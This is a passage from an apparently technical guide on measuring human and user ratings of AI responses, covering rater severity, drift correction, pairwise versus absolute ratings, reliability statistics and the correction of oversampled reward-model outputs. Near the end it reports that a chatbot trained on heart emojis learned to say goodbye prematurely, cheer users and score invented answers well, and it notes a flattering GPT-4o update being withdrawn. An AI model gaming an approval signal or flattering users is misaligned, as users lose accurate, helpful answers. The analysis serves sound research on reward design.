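|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 3.8 (A) | 3.9 (B) | +0.1 |
| Reference responses | 3.5 | 3.2 | −0.3 |
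| Model minus references | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| Model, standardised within each month | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The raw ratings show a gain of 0.1. But the raters scored the same reference responses 0.3 points lower in June than in January, so model B would have scored 4.2 by January's standards, and the corrected gain is 0.4.

Standardising within each month hides the gain completely. It subtracts the month's average from every rating, and if model B produced all of June's responses, that average is model B's own score. If the average also includes the references, and they make up a tenth of each month's ratings, the subtraction leaves only a tenth of the true gain, or 0.04 points.

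The correction assumes that the reference responses deserve the same rating in both months. An answer about a shop's opening hours or the latest version of some software may have been right in January and wrong by June, so the references should be about things that don't change. Raters also mustn't recognise the references, or they may repeat their old ratings. The drift estimate has some error too. If there are 50 references, and the change in rating from January to June has a standard deviation of 1 point across them, the drift could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.6.

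Subtracting 0.3 from everything also assumes that raters became stricter by the same number of points all along the scale. In the Rasch model, the same increase in severity lowers the expected rating of a response near the top by less than that of one in the middle. If we use the earlier cut-points and treat each average as the expected rating of a single response, the increase that moves the references from 3.5 to 3.2 lowers model B's average by only about a quarter of a point, so the corrected gain is about a third of a point instead of 0.4. Using references from every part of the scale shows these differences.

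Whether to correct the ratings depends on what the developer wants to know. The corrected difference of 0.4 is the right kind of number for finding out whether model B is better than model A. But if the references' ratings fell because expectations rose everywhere, users in June would be less satisfied with a January answer, and the uncorrected 3.9 is closer to how they feel about model B. To investigate, the developer can recruit a new panel in June in the same way as the January panel. If the new raters also give the references about 3.2, expectations have probably changed in general. If they give 3.5, the drift is more likely a habit the old panel has picked up.

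Reference responses link one month to another. Overlapping assignments, where several people rate the same responses, link one rater to another. Suppose Ana rates ten responses and averages 4.1, while Ben rates ten others and averages 3.3. Ben may be stricter, or he may have had worse responses. If both also rate five responses in common, and Ben comes out 0.6 lower on those, severity probably accounts for most of the gap. Not every pair of raters has to share responses, as long as a chain of shared responses connects the whole panel. (Differences in severity also add to the error of any average that comes from only a few raters.)

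This assumes that Ben is as strict on the shared responses as on the rest. Overlap within a month also can't reveal drift that affects every rater, because if they all become stricter together, they still agree with one another.

### Estimating severity from all the ratings at once

Once the ratings overlap, a many-facet Rasch model can use all the links between raters to estimate response quality, rater severity and cut-points jointly. It can also estimate severity separately for each month, provided that reference responses connect the months.

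The plain version makes strong assumptions. Mignemi and colleagues explain that it treats all raters as equally consistent, each rater as equally strict with every subject, and the order of the items as irrelevant. Their model relaxes all three assumptions. It includes a separate bias for each combination of rater and subject, and lets each rating depend on the quality of the item that rater judged just before. This takes a lot of data, and they advise against using a small panel, such as five people, to estimate how raters in general vary.

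*Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies Rasch models to hate-speech ratings, takes the stricter view that the data should fit the model, so the model shouldn't be changed to fit the data. In the Rasch tradition, poor fit is information about the raters, the questions or the thing being measured, and adding parameters to improve the fit would discard that information. Developers therefore have good reason to look at the badly fitting raters before using a more flexible model. One of them may be rating politeness after being asked to rate usefulness, and an extra parameter would make that mistake harder to notice.

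Mixed ordinal models use similar cut-points but treat the raters' severities as draws from a common distribution, which protects against overcorrecting raters who have rated few responses. As a simplified example, suppose severities have a standard deviation of 0.5 rating points and individual ratings have a further random error with a standard deviation of 1. If a rater averages 1 point below the panel, the estimated severity is 0.33 points after two shared responses, 0.71 after ten and 0.96 after a hundred. These models assume that the raters come from one population, so a panel that mixes lawyers with students may need a separate average severity for each group.

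### Users who each judge a different conversation

These methods don't work well for ordinary users, because each user rates a conversation nobody else had, and only they know what they needed from it. Survey researchers face the same difficulty when they ask people about their own health or political influence.

King and colleagues propose anchoring vignettes. People rate themselves, then use the same scale to rate hypothetical people, usually five to seven, described in short texts. One set describes people without clean drinking water, ranging from Alison, whose neighbours are about to vote in a candidate who has promised to fix the problem, to Moses, who can't vote and suffers in silence. Respondents rate how much say each person has in getting the government to address the issues that interest them.

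For an AI assistant, the vignettes could be short transcripts. Suppose Dev and Mia each rate their own conversation 3, then rate a transcript in which the assistant answers half the question and another in which it answers all of it. Dev gives these a 2 and a 4, so his own conversation falls between them. Mia gives them a 4 and a 5, so hers falls below both. So Dev was more satisfied than Mia, although both rated their conversations 3.

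The correction can reverse a result. *Anchoring Vignettes (II)*, a blog post about the method, reports that people's own ratings suggested more political influence in China than in Mexico. The vignettes showed the opposite, because Chinese respondents had lower standards for what counted as having a say. The post adds that giving the vignettes to a subsample is enough to measure these systematic differences, so a product wouldn't need to show them to every user.

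King and colleagues name two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale the same way for themselves and for the vignettes. A user might violate it by forgiving an invented refund date in a stranger's transcript but not one that sent them on a wasted trip to the shop. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands each vignette the same way, apart from random error. This could fail for a transcript about code, because a programmer would notice a bug that other readers would miss.

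### Keeping only differences within each rater

Per-rater standardisation subtracts each rater's average from their ratings and usually divides by their standard deviation. It doesn't require raters to rate any of the same responses, but it assumes that every rater received an equally good and equally varied set. If a rater's average is low because they received worse responses, standardising wrongly raises all their ratings. It also removes information about how satisfied each rater was overall, since a rater who was happy with everything and one who was happy with nothing both end up with an average of zero.

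Normalising raters' scores can do harm even when the only aim is a ranking. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote John Langford, who tried normalising reviewers' scores as programme chair of a large machine learning conference in 2012 and "generally found it significantly harmful". One problem they point to is that reviewers often give too few scores to estimate a correction for each of them.

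Bao and colleagues show how to adjust for a rater's average without discarding it. To study which hypotheses scientists would be willing to adopt, they split each rating into the scientist's average and the difference from that average, then entered both into a regression. The differences show what makes a scientist prefer one idea to another, while the averages account for lasting tendencies such as generosity.

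They also found that senior scientists were less willing to adopt AI-generated ideas, although seniority did not affect their ratings of the ideas' quality. How severely a person rates can therefore depend on the question, so a correction for severity estimated from accuracy ratings may not carry over to satisfaction ratings.

To train a reward model, the researchers turned the ratings into comparisons. Each scientist had rated five hypotheses from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and the probability of being true. The researchers ranked the five on each criterion and kept only neighbouring pairs, without ties. When they used all the pairs, many of which follow from the others, the reward model reached about 90% accuracy in training but less than 60% on new data. The loss for a pair was

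$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l) - \lambda m\big),$$

where $m$ is the difference between the two ratings and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. A preference of 8 over 3 therefore calls for a larger gap in reward scores than a preference of 8 over 7.

The reward model for biology matched scientists' judgments on 69% of new pairs for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. Leading general-purpose reward models were close to chance. In conference peer reviews, which the researchers used as a rough benchmark for human agreement, one reviewer's preference between two papers matched another's 61% of the time.

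This conversion assumes that a scientist kept the same standard across five hypotheses in one sitting, which is much more plausible than a constant standard across 5,000 people or six months. However, it discards the absolute level of the ratings, so a scientist who gave two ideas 9 and 8 and one who gave them 2 and 1 contribute identical training data. The margin also brings back some of the scale problem, because someone who uses the whole range from 1 to 9 produces larger values of $m$ than someone who stays between 4 and 6, even if they feel equally strongly.

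Wang and Shah disprove a common justification for this approach, that only each rater's ranking is reliable once raters' scales differ in unknown ways. In their simplest case, there are two items and two reviewers, and each reviewer scores one item, chosen at random. Each reviewer may distort the scale in any way, as long as better items get higher scores. Rankings contain no information here, because neither reviewer scored both items.

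Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better of two items 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. Each reviewer scores only one item. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, it scores 0.8 higher than the other (0.9 against 0.1). If the strict reviewer gets it, it scores 0.4 lower (0.3 against 0.7). Always choosing the higher-scoring item is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. But the gap is larger when that choice is right, and this holds for any pair of reviewers whose scores would mislead in one of the two assignments. To get the difference between the gaps, add the amounts by which each reviewer would score the better item above the worse one. This sum is always positive.

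Wang and Shah's rule uses this by choosing the higher-scored item with a probability that grows with the gap between the scores. With one of the functions they suggest, the rule is right 54% of the time in this example. They prove that it beats guessing whatever the distortions, and that no deterministic rule can guarantee this.

An advantage of 4 percentage points won't help many developers directly, and the rule recovers only the order of the items, not their absolute level. It also depends on random assignment, so it can't compare January's ratings of model A with June's ratings of model B. Wang and Shah had careful settings such as peer review in mind, and warn that quick crowd work may produce scores that don't match the raters' own rankings. The result still shows that turning ratings into rankings discards information, even when the scales are as distorted as the assumptions allow.

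### What cancels in a comparison

When one rater compares two responses at one sitting, the rater's severity cancels in the difference, just as $c(x)$ does for two responses to the same prompt. A slow drift in severity also cancels. If the rater chooses between the responses directly, the cut-points don't matter either, because the rater isn't using a rating scale.

If a comparison is derived from two ratings, it still depends on the rater's cut-points. If a lenient rater gives both responses a 5, a procedure that drops ties discards the pair. As models improve and ratings cluster at the top of the scale, this procedure will discard pairs of good responses first.

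A change in raters' criteria doesn't cancel out in a comparison, because it can change one answer's quality more than the other's. Suppose raters judge an answer by its correctness plus some multiple of its detail. Answer A has 2 units of correctness and no detail, while B has 1 unit of correctness and 2 of detail. If a unit of detail counts for a quarter as much as a unit of correctness, A is ahead by 0.5, and under the Bradley-Terry formula 62% of raters choose it. If raters later value detail as much as correctness, B is ahead by 1 and only 27% choose A. Bao and colleagues argue that scientists' standards for novelty and feasibility keep changing in this way, so a reward model trained on today's judgements captures only current taste. To detect such a change, a developer can repeat a fixed set of pairs every month, as with single reference responses.

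Order effects don't cancel out either. When Bao and colleagues asked language models which of two hypotheses was better, the answers changed considerably if the hypotheses were swapped or the question asked which was worse. Showing each pair in both orders to equal numbers of raters balances out a preference for one position. The earlier results on tones suggest a different problem for comparisons made from ratings. If raters judge each response to be more like the one before it than it really is, two responses in a row will get ratings that are too close together.

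Finally, a rater may favour one of the two responses for personal reasons. Scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the scientists' quality ratings. If only one hypothesis in a pair resembles the scientist's own, that preference biases the comparison. Averaging out the bias requires other people to judge the same pair, which isn't possible when a study relies on each paper's own author.

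## Measuring the noise in each format

A rater's severity affects both responses in a comparison equally, so raters should agree more about which response is better than about how good each one is. Most experiments find that they do, but the size of the advantage depends on how the researchers calculated agreement, which judgements they discarded and whether they counted the raters' time.

### Letting one rater rate both responses

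Suppose rater $r$ gives response $i$ the rating

$$y_{ir} = q_i - s_r + e_{ir},$$

where $q_i$ is the response's quality, $s_r$ is the rater's severity and $e_{ir}$ is everything else that affects the rating, such as mood or personal taste. Severity has variance $\tau^2$ across raters, and the remaining error has variance $\sigma^2$ (so $\sigma$ is now a standard deviation, not the logistic function). If rater $r$ rates response A and rater $t$ rates response B, the difference between the ratings is

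$$y_{Ar} - y_{Bt} = (q_A - q_B) - (s_r - s_t) + (e_{Ar} - e_{Bt}).$$

If different raters rate the two responses, the difference between their ratings contains two independent severities and two independent errors, so its noise variance is $2(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$. If rater $r$ rates both responses, $s_r$ cancels and the variance falls to $2\sigma^2$.

With $\sigma = 0.8$ and $\tau = 0.6$ rating points, the variance of the difference between the two ratings is 2.0 for different raters and 1.28 for the same rater. If A is really 1 point better than B, different raters put A ahead 76% of the time and a single rater does so 81% of the time, assuming normal errors and ignoring the rounding to whole points. A developer can therefore get part of the advantage of comparisons by having one person rate both responses. A fair test of comparisons should use pairs of ratings from the same rater as the baseline.

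*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes ratings that NVIDIA collected this way, partly so that a much better response would get a much higher rating. Seeing the second response can change what people notice, but the two responses don't have to appear together. If a rater scores them an hour apart, the rater's severity still cancels out of the difference between the scores, unless it has changed in the meantime.

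But the design makes the overall level noisier. If ten raters each rate both responses, the average of their 20 ratings has a noise variance of $0.36/10 + 0.64/20 = 0.068$. If 20 raters each rate one response, the variance is $0.36/20 + 0.64/20 = 0.050$. With these values, having the same people rate both responses cuts the noise variance of the difference by 36% and raises that of the level by 36%.

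### Three reliability coefficients

An intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. If quality has variance $v$, the value for a single rating is

$$\frac{v}{v + \tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

With $v = 1$ and the same noise as before, this is 0.50. Averaging several raters' judgements reduces the noise. If one judgement has reliability $r$, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ judgements as $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$. For 12 raters, this is 0.92. Some versions of the intraclass correlation leave out $\tau^2$, so raters who differ only in severity count as agreeing perfectly.

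Cohen's kappa corrects agreement between two raters for chance. If they agree on a share $p_o$ of the items and would agree on a share $p_e$ by chance, kappa is $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$. Weighted kappa adapts this to ordered scales. With quadratic weights, it equals $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the average squared difference between the two raters' answers and $D_e$ is the average we would expect if we randomly shuffled one rater's answers. A disagreement between 1 and 5 therefore counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5.

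To measure split-half reliability, researchers randomly divide the judgements of each item into two halves, calculate a score from each half and correlate the two sets of scores. They usually repeat this with many random splits and average the correlations. The method works for any format that produces a score for each item.

Comparing a kappa for ratings with a kappa for choices can be misleading. Suppose two raters agree on 90% of their answers. If they are choosing between two responses shown in random order, each position wins about half the time, so chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is about 0.80. If they are marking responses as satisfactory or not, and each approves 90% of them, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is only 0.44. Kappa for satisfaction ratings therefore tends to fall as a product improves, even if raters disagree no more often.

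In the variance model, two raters' ratings of single responses correlate at 0.50. If we pair responses at random and subtract each rater's rating of one from their rating of the other, the two raters' differences correlate at $v/(v+\sigma^2) = 0.61$. If half the variance in quality lies between prompts and both responses in each pair answer the same prompt, the responses are closer in quality and the correlation drops to 0.44. All three calculations use the same ratings, with no direct comparisons.

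### What the experiments found

Wolfert and Kucherenko (2021), in *To Rate or Not To Rate*, studied short videos of an animated character that gestures while speaking. Three models of varying quality generated the gestures. The analysis used 100 participants. For ten pairs of videos, each participant chose the more human-like video or "equal", and for another ten pairs, they rated each video from 1 to 5. Half of the participants started with the comparisons and half with the ratings.

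The intraclass correlation for the average of 12 participants was 0.62 for ratings and 0.77 for comparisons. Weighted kappa, which describes a single participant, was 0.14 for ratings and 0.23 for comparisons. By the Spearman-Brown formula, ratings would need about 25 participants to match the 0.77 that comparisons reached with 12.

That probably overstates the advantage of comparisons. The coefficient for ratings counted differences in participants' severity as disagreement. Each participant rated both videos, so the researchers could have removed those differences by subtracting one rating from the other. The two coefficients also describe different things, since the one for ratings depends on how much the videos varied and the one for comparisons depends on how much the gaps within pairs varied. The larger difference in quality between models showed up in both formats.

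*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares agreement between raters in the two formats. Eight people rated how well ten captions described their images, from 1 to 5. They also made ten choices between captions of different images and ten between captions of the same image. To compare the formats, the researchers converted each person's ratings into choices, dropping ties, and calculated the average kappa between raters. It was 0.69 for converted ratings, 0.85 for comparisons across images and 0.78 for comparisons within an image.

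The difficulty of the pairs accounts for some of the difference. In the comparisons across images, the captions' reference ratings differed by an average of 2.57 points, compared with about 1.4 across all pairs of the ten rated captions. But the gap was only 1.16 points for captions of the same image, and people still agreed more than in the converted ratings. That favours comparisons, though the evidence from ten pairs is weak. All the disagreement in the comparisons across images came from one participant, who twice gave a different answer from everyone else.

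The largest of these experiments used best-worst scaling, where people see several items and pick the best and the worst. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, measured how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. Twenty workers rated each term from −4 to 4. For best-worst scaling, ten workers judged each of about 6,400 sets of four terms, so each format used about 64,000 annotations.

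Split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings, and best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many annotations. The difference was much larger for difficult phrases, such as positive phrases containing a negation ("nothing wrong"), where reliability was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings. The researchers also showed 180 terms twice to the same workers, whose second rating differed from the first 37% of the time, by an average of 1.27 points. A rater's severity can't explain those changes unless it drifted, so a good part of the noise must come from $\sigma^2$, which remains even when one rater scores both items.

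However, one best-worst annotation contains more information than one rating. Choosing the best and worst of A, B, C and D settles five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. It also takes more work, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure how much. At a reliability of 0.95, the saving disappears if judging a set of four takes more than about 3.3 times as long as giving one rating. That may be unlikely for single words, but four long AI responses take about four times as long to read as one.

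*QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) includes a small test of both formats with a language model as the judge. The researchers ranked ten documents by writing style and asked GPT-3.5-Turbo either to rate each document from 1 to 10 or to judge all 45 pairs. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) with the researchers' ranking was 0.61 for ratings and 0.79 for comparisons. Without ties, that would mean about 36 and 40 of the 45 pairs were in the researchers' order. But the comparisons used 45 judgements and the ratings only 10, and averaging several ratings of each document might have closed some of the gap. GPT-3.5-Turbo is also an old model, so developers should repeat the test with the judge they plan to use.

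Which format works better can also depend on what separates the responses. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers evaluate four fairly similar chatbots. Some workers chose between two bots' replies at every turn of a conversation, while others chose between two finished conversations. A further group talked to one bot, marked each reply as good or not and gave a rating from 1 to 5 at the end. This table shows how often the bot that the researchers expected to be better won on overall preference:

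| What differed between the bots | Choice at each turn | Choice between conversations | Marks at each turn | Rating at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Size of the model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Training on dialogue | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

People noticed differences in length much more easily when they saw both bots. Single-bot ratings were slightly better at detecting the difference in size, and turn-by-turn choices worked best when one bot made less sense in context.

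These percentages reflect more than noise. To get a win rate from ratings, the researchers drew ratings of two bots at random and checked which was higher, so most pairs probably came from different workers and included the extra $2\tau^2$. For choices at each turn, they counted the bot that won more turns as the winner of the whole conversation, which raised the win rate for dialogue training from 82% to 93%. The ratings at the end also varied more over time than the other methods' results.

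### How filtering raises agreement

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.878 for their preferences and compare it with 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2. Both figures describe data from which the researchers had removed many of the disagreements:

| Stage | Helpfulness ratings | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Initial ratings; raw preferences | 0.465 | 0.489 |
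| After changes to guidelines and quality control | 0.706 | |
| After removing outliers and disputed items | 0.791 | 0.843 |
| After also dropping preferences that averaged zero | | 0.878 |

The earliest figures are almost equal, so they provide little evidence that the preferences were less noisy. They may not match exactly, because the guidelines changed during the project and the two scales have different numbers of points.

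Keeping the most similar judgements raises agreement even when the annotators have no real opinion. In the earlier example of five annotators tossing coins, keeping three who agree produces a kappa of 1, although every verdict is random. Dropping preferences that average zero has the same effect with three annotators, because it removes every pair on which their coins landed differently.

Filtering can still improve training data by removing careless work. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues also excluded annotators who consistently disagreed with others, and had people review every annotation at least twice. But the final dataset left out about half of all annotations, which roughly doubled the cost of each one it kept.

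Discarding disputed responses can also distort satisfaction rates. A response that satisfies half of users is likely to split the raters too. If the developer removes such responses, the remaining data will contain too many responses that nearly everyone likes or dislikes.

### Information and cost per judgement

A rating from 1 to 5 can carry up to 2.3 bits of information, while a choice between two responses carries at most 1. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) analyses whether this difference makes ratings more efficient. It assumes that a rating is an item's quality plus random noise, and that a comparison depends on the difference in quality plus noise, as in the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models.

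Suppose people make $n$ ratings of $d$ responses. Each response gets $n/d$ ratings, so its average has variance $\sigma^2 d/n$, and the total squared error over all responses is $\sigma^2 d^2/n$. Shah and colleagues prove that the best possible error with comparisons scales in the same way, apart from constant factors. Neither format gains an advantage as a study grows, so the choice depends on the noise in a single judgement. A small pilot can therefore help choose a format for a large project.

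The constant factors can matter, though. Suppose a rater compares two responses by forming the same impressions that would have led to two ratings, then reports only which response seemed better. If the responses are nearly equal in quality, the developer needs about 157 such comparisons to estimate the gap as precisely as with 100 pairs of ratings (again ignoring rounding). If the gap is twice the standard deviation of the noise in the difference between the two ratings, the developer needs about 760, because almost everyone picks the same response and their choices give little information about how much better it is.

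For nearly equal responses, a comparison is as informative as two ratings from one rater if its noise variance is 36% lower, or about 0.81 instead of 1.28. Ratings are more efficient unless comparing reduces the variance by at least that much, which is plausible when people can see small differences side by side that a five-point scale can't record.

The theory also assumes that comparisons link all the responses, directly or through others. Comparing every response with one common response keeps the error near its minimum, while comparing each response only with its neighbours in a chain makes the error grow at least as fast as $d^3/n$. However well the responses are linked, comparisons can't determine the absolute level of quality, so Shah and colleagues set the average quality to zero, and their result covers only relative quality.

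The two formats also differ in how long they take. In Wolfert and Kucherenko's experiment, comparing two videos took 25 seconds and rating both took 31, although participants could play both videos at once only when comparing. In the caption experiment, a comparison took about 9.5 seconds and a single rating about 10.2, so rating two captions took about twice as long as comparing them. Minni and colleagues mention an experiment on paintings in which a comparison took 10 seconds and a rating took 27.

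When AI responses are long, raters spend most of their time reading. If each response takes 90 seconds to read and each decision takes 10, a comparison takes 190 seconds and two ratings take 200. For about 5% more time, the developer gets two absolute ratings as well as the difference between them. Asking raters afterwards which response is better adds another 10 seconds and can break ties, though their answer won't be independent of their ratings.

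Ratings can also save time when there are many models to compare. In the chatbot study, rating a model on three questions took 4.39 hours of work, or about 18 hours for four models. Pairwise choices at every turn took 5.73 hours for each pair of models and each question, or about 52 hours for three pairs and three questions. The two methods did not reach the same precision in those hours, so Smith and colleagues separately estimated how much time each needed for a statistically significant result. The best method again depended on which models they compared.

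### A pilot study

A developer can choose between the formats with a pilot on the kind of responses the reward model will score:

1. Take about 100 prompts from real use, with two responses to each. Choosing pairs with obvious differences would make every format look reliable.
2. Assign raters at random to three groups. One group compares the two responses, another rates both with other work in between, and the third rates only one response from each pair. Get at least six judgements of each item in each group and record the time, including time spent on judgements that are later discarded.
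3. Label the responses in each pair A and B at random. Express every result as a gap, either the share of raters who chose A or A's average rating minus B's. Calculate the split-half reliability of these gaps, keeping ties and outliers.
4. Use the Spearman-Brown formula to compare the formats for the same amount of time.
5. For the ratings, also calculate the split-half reliability of each response's average, without subtracting anything for the prompt. This measures whether raters agree about the level.

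For step 4, suppose one comparison has a reliability of 0.25 and takes 60 seconds, while rating both responses has a reliability of 0.22 and takes 75 seconds. In ten minutes, the developer can collect ten comparisons with a combined reliability of 0.77, or eight pairs of ratings with a combined reliability of 0.69. With 100 prompts, each of these estimates has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so a difference this small shouldn't determine the choice of format on its own. If the developer needs to know whether responses are acceptable as well as which is better, the ratings may be worth the small loss in reliability.

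The second group helps separate the effect of severity from the effect of comparing. If its gaps are much more reliable than those from the third group, severity was causing a lot of the noise. If the comparisons are even more reliable, seeing both responses together probably helped.

High agreement about which response is better does not show that raters agree about how good either one is. In the earlier example with randomly matched pairs, the differences between one rater's two ratings had a reliability of 0.61. If the standard deviation of rater severity rises from 0.6 to 1.5 points, that figure stays the same, because severity still cancels in the subtraction. But the reliability of a single rating falls from 0.50 to 0.26, so raters agree much less about whether either response is acceptable.

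Raters can agree even about level and still all make the same mistake. If nobody checks the shop's refund policy, they may all give the response with the invented date a 5, and every coefficient in the pilot will be high. To find such mistakes, the developer needs some responses whose original users reported whether they got what they needed.

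## Collecting satisfaction signals from deployed systems

Users of a deployed assistant know what they wanted, and some find out later whether the answer worked. A satisfaction signal is anything they say or do that indicates whether a response satisfied them. Some signals are explicit, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a star rating. Developers must infer others from what users write or do next, such as complaining, rephrasing the question or clicking on a search result.

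Satisfaction signals from deployed systems are plentiful and cheap to collect, and they come from the people whose satisfaction the developer wants to predict. Like absolute ratings, most of them apply to a single response or conversation. But the developer doesn't control who gives a judgement or what it is about, so a reward model trained on these signals can predict them very well and still give a wrong estimate of how many users were satisfied.

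### Hearts on Meta's assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot on heart emojis, which users could add by holding a finger on a response. The researchers wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction.

To check the link, they looked at whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They fitted a logistic regression that controlled for several differences between users, such as how many prompts they sent on the first day. If the share of a user's first-day responses with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. For the same increase in the share with a thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower.

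Hearts came out only slightly ahead, since a 7% fall in the odds is about as large an effect as a 7.5% rise. A 10-percentage-point increase is also enormous for this signal, because users put hearts on only about 0.1% of responses. And the regression can't rule out that warm, sociable people both use more emojis and chat for longer.

The researchers collected a million responses, each with up to ten preceding turns of conversation, and labelled them 1 if they had received a heart and 0 if not. At the natural rate, only about 1,000 of the million would have had hearts, so the researchers raised the share to 10%. They then trained a reward model called P[Love], a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to output a probability $p$. The loss is $-\log p$ for a response with a heart and $-\log(1-p)$ for one without. On later conversations, a response with a heart scored higher than one without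 85% of the time.

### Correcting for the extra hearts

Because the training data contained far too many hearts, the outputs are far too high to be real probabilities. Correcting them requires only one number. Suppose a developer keeps a fraction $k_1$ of the responses with hearts and a fraction $k_0$ of the others, chosen at random within each group. For every kind of response, the odds of a heart in the training data are then $k_1/k_0$ times the real odds. With hearts raised from 0.1% to 10%, this factor is

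$$\frac{0.1/0.9}{0.001/0.999} = 111, \qquad \ln 111 \approx 4.71.$$

To recover the real probability of a heart, subtract 4.71 from the log-odds of the output:

$$p_{\text{real}} = \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - 4.71\right).$$

| Output of the trained model | Real probability of a heart |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.9% |
| 0.90 | 7.5% |
| 0.99 | 47% |

The correction doesn't change the order of the responses, so a developer who only wants the best of several drafts can skip it. It does matter for thresholds and averages. An assistant whose responses all score 0.3 has a real heart rate of 0.38%. Another whose responses score 0.5 half the time and 0.1 the rest has the same average score, but its real rate is 0.50%. The developer should therefore convert each score before averaging.

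The constant is correct only if selection depended on the label alone. If the developer took responses with hearts from the whole year and the others from last week, or left out short conversations without hearts, no single constant would correct every score. Even a perfectly corrected output is only the probability that a response receives a heart.

### Predicting hearts and training for them

Han and colleagues tested whether P[Love] could predict how users would react to a new version of the chatbot. They averaged its scores over a fixed set of 10,000 prompts for each of ten versions, then compared the averages with the change in how often users gave hearts when they tried each version. None of the versions had been trained for hearts. The correlation was 0.95, though with only ten versions, values from about 0.80 to 0.99 are plausible. The correlation also doesn't depend on the level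 or unit of the scores, so it would be the same if every predicted change were doubled.

The researchers then trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model. The weights on helpfulness and safety scores were the same for all three, but the weight on P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigned users to one of the three.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
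| Average P[Love] | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

P[Love] rose by 18% and 33%, slightly overpredicting the actual gains of 9.7% and 28%, but by no more than chance could explain. At a rate of 0.1%, a million prompts produce about 1,000 hearts, and the 95% intervals for the gains run from 1% to 19% and from 19% to 37%. These intervals are probably too narrow because they treat every prompt as independent, although one user who loves emojis can contribute many hearts. The 28% gain is large enough to stay above zero with wider intervals, but the 9.7% gain might not be.

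Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little because the helpfulness score comes from a Bradley-Terry model and has no fixed zero. Adding 10 to every score would turn the 16% loss into a 2% loss. Differences in score are easier to interpret, since all three versions answered the same prompts. If the score still has the unit it had in training, a drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original version's response about 56% of the time.

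The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Responses hardly changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The two versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one with the higher weight began ending conversations that users hadn't finished. It overused sign-offs such as "bye, sending love!" and in one case kept saying goodbye to someone who was typing gibberish.

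The chatbot had learned this from its users, who often gave a heart to close a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. P[Love] was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to refusals that were correct. A cheerful response with an invented refund date could therefore do well. (OpenAI had its own trouble with user approval the same year, when it withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o.)

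Han and colleagues suggest rewarding P[Love] only when a response has a high helpfulness score, instead of adding the two scores. That would stop goodbyes from making up for unhelpful answers, but it needs a threshold for "helpful enough", which a helpfulness score learned from comparisons doesn't supply.

### Who responds, and what silence means

If dissatisfied users never send hearts, the chance of a heart is the chance that the user is satisfied multiplied by the chance that a satisfied user sends one. Suppose an answer about refunds and a kind message after a bad day each satisfy 60% of users. If 1 in 2,000 satisfied users sends a heart for the refund answer and 1 in 200 for the kind message, the kind message is ten times as likely to get a heart. A friendly goodbye can also raise the number of hearts without satisfying more users.

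The absence of a reaction gives a developer almost no information about whether a user was satisfied. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied and 0.1% send a heart, all of them satisfied. Of the remaining 99.9%, 69.97% are satisfied. Users who send no heart include people who never use emojis, people who copied the answer and left, and people who gave up. A label of 0 in Meta's training data therefore means "no heart", and treating it as "dissatisfied" would be wrong for most of these users in this example.

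Adding a thumbs-down button helps only partly, because satisfied and dissatisfied users may vote at different rates. Let $q$ be the share of satisfied users, $a$ the chance that a satisfied user presses thumbs-up, and $b$ the chance that a dissatisfied user presses thumbs-down. The odds that a given vote is positive are then $\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{a}{b}$. If 80% of users are satisfied, but 1% of satisfied users and 4% of dissatisfied users vote, half of all votes will be negative.

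This is the same problem as oversampling, except that users determine which responses get rated. Meta's researchers knew that their oversampling factor was 111, but nobody knows $a/b$. If $a/b$ were the same for every prompt, all the log-odds would be off by the same constant. It probably varies, because people who ask about code and people who want company have different feedback habits. The error in the log-odds then depends on the prompt, like the free constant $c(x)$ in a reward model trained on comparisons. Moving the feedback buttons can also change the ratio, which would look like a change in satisfaction.

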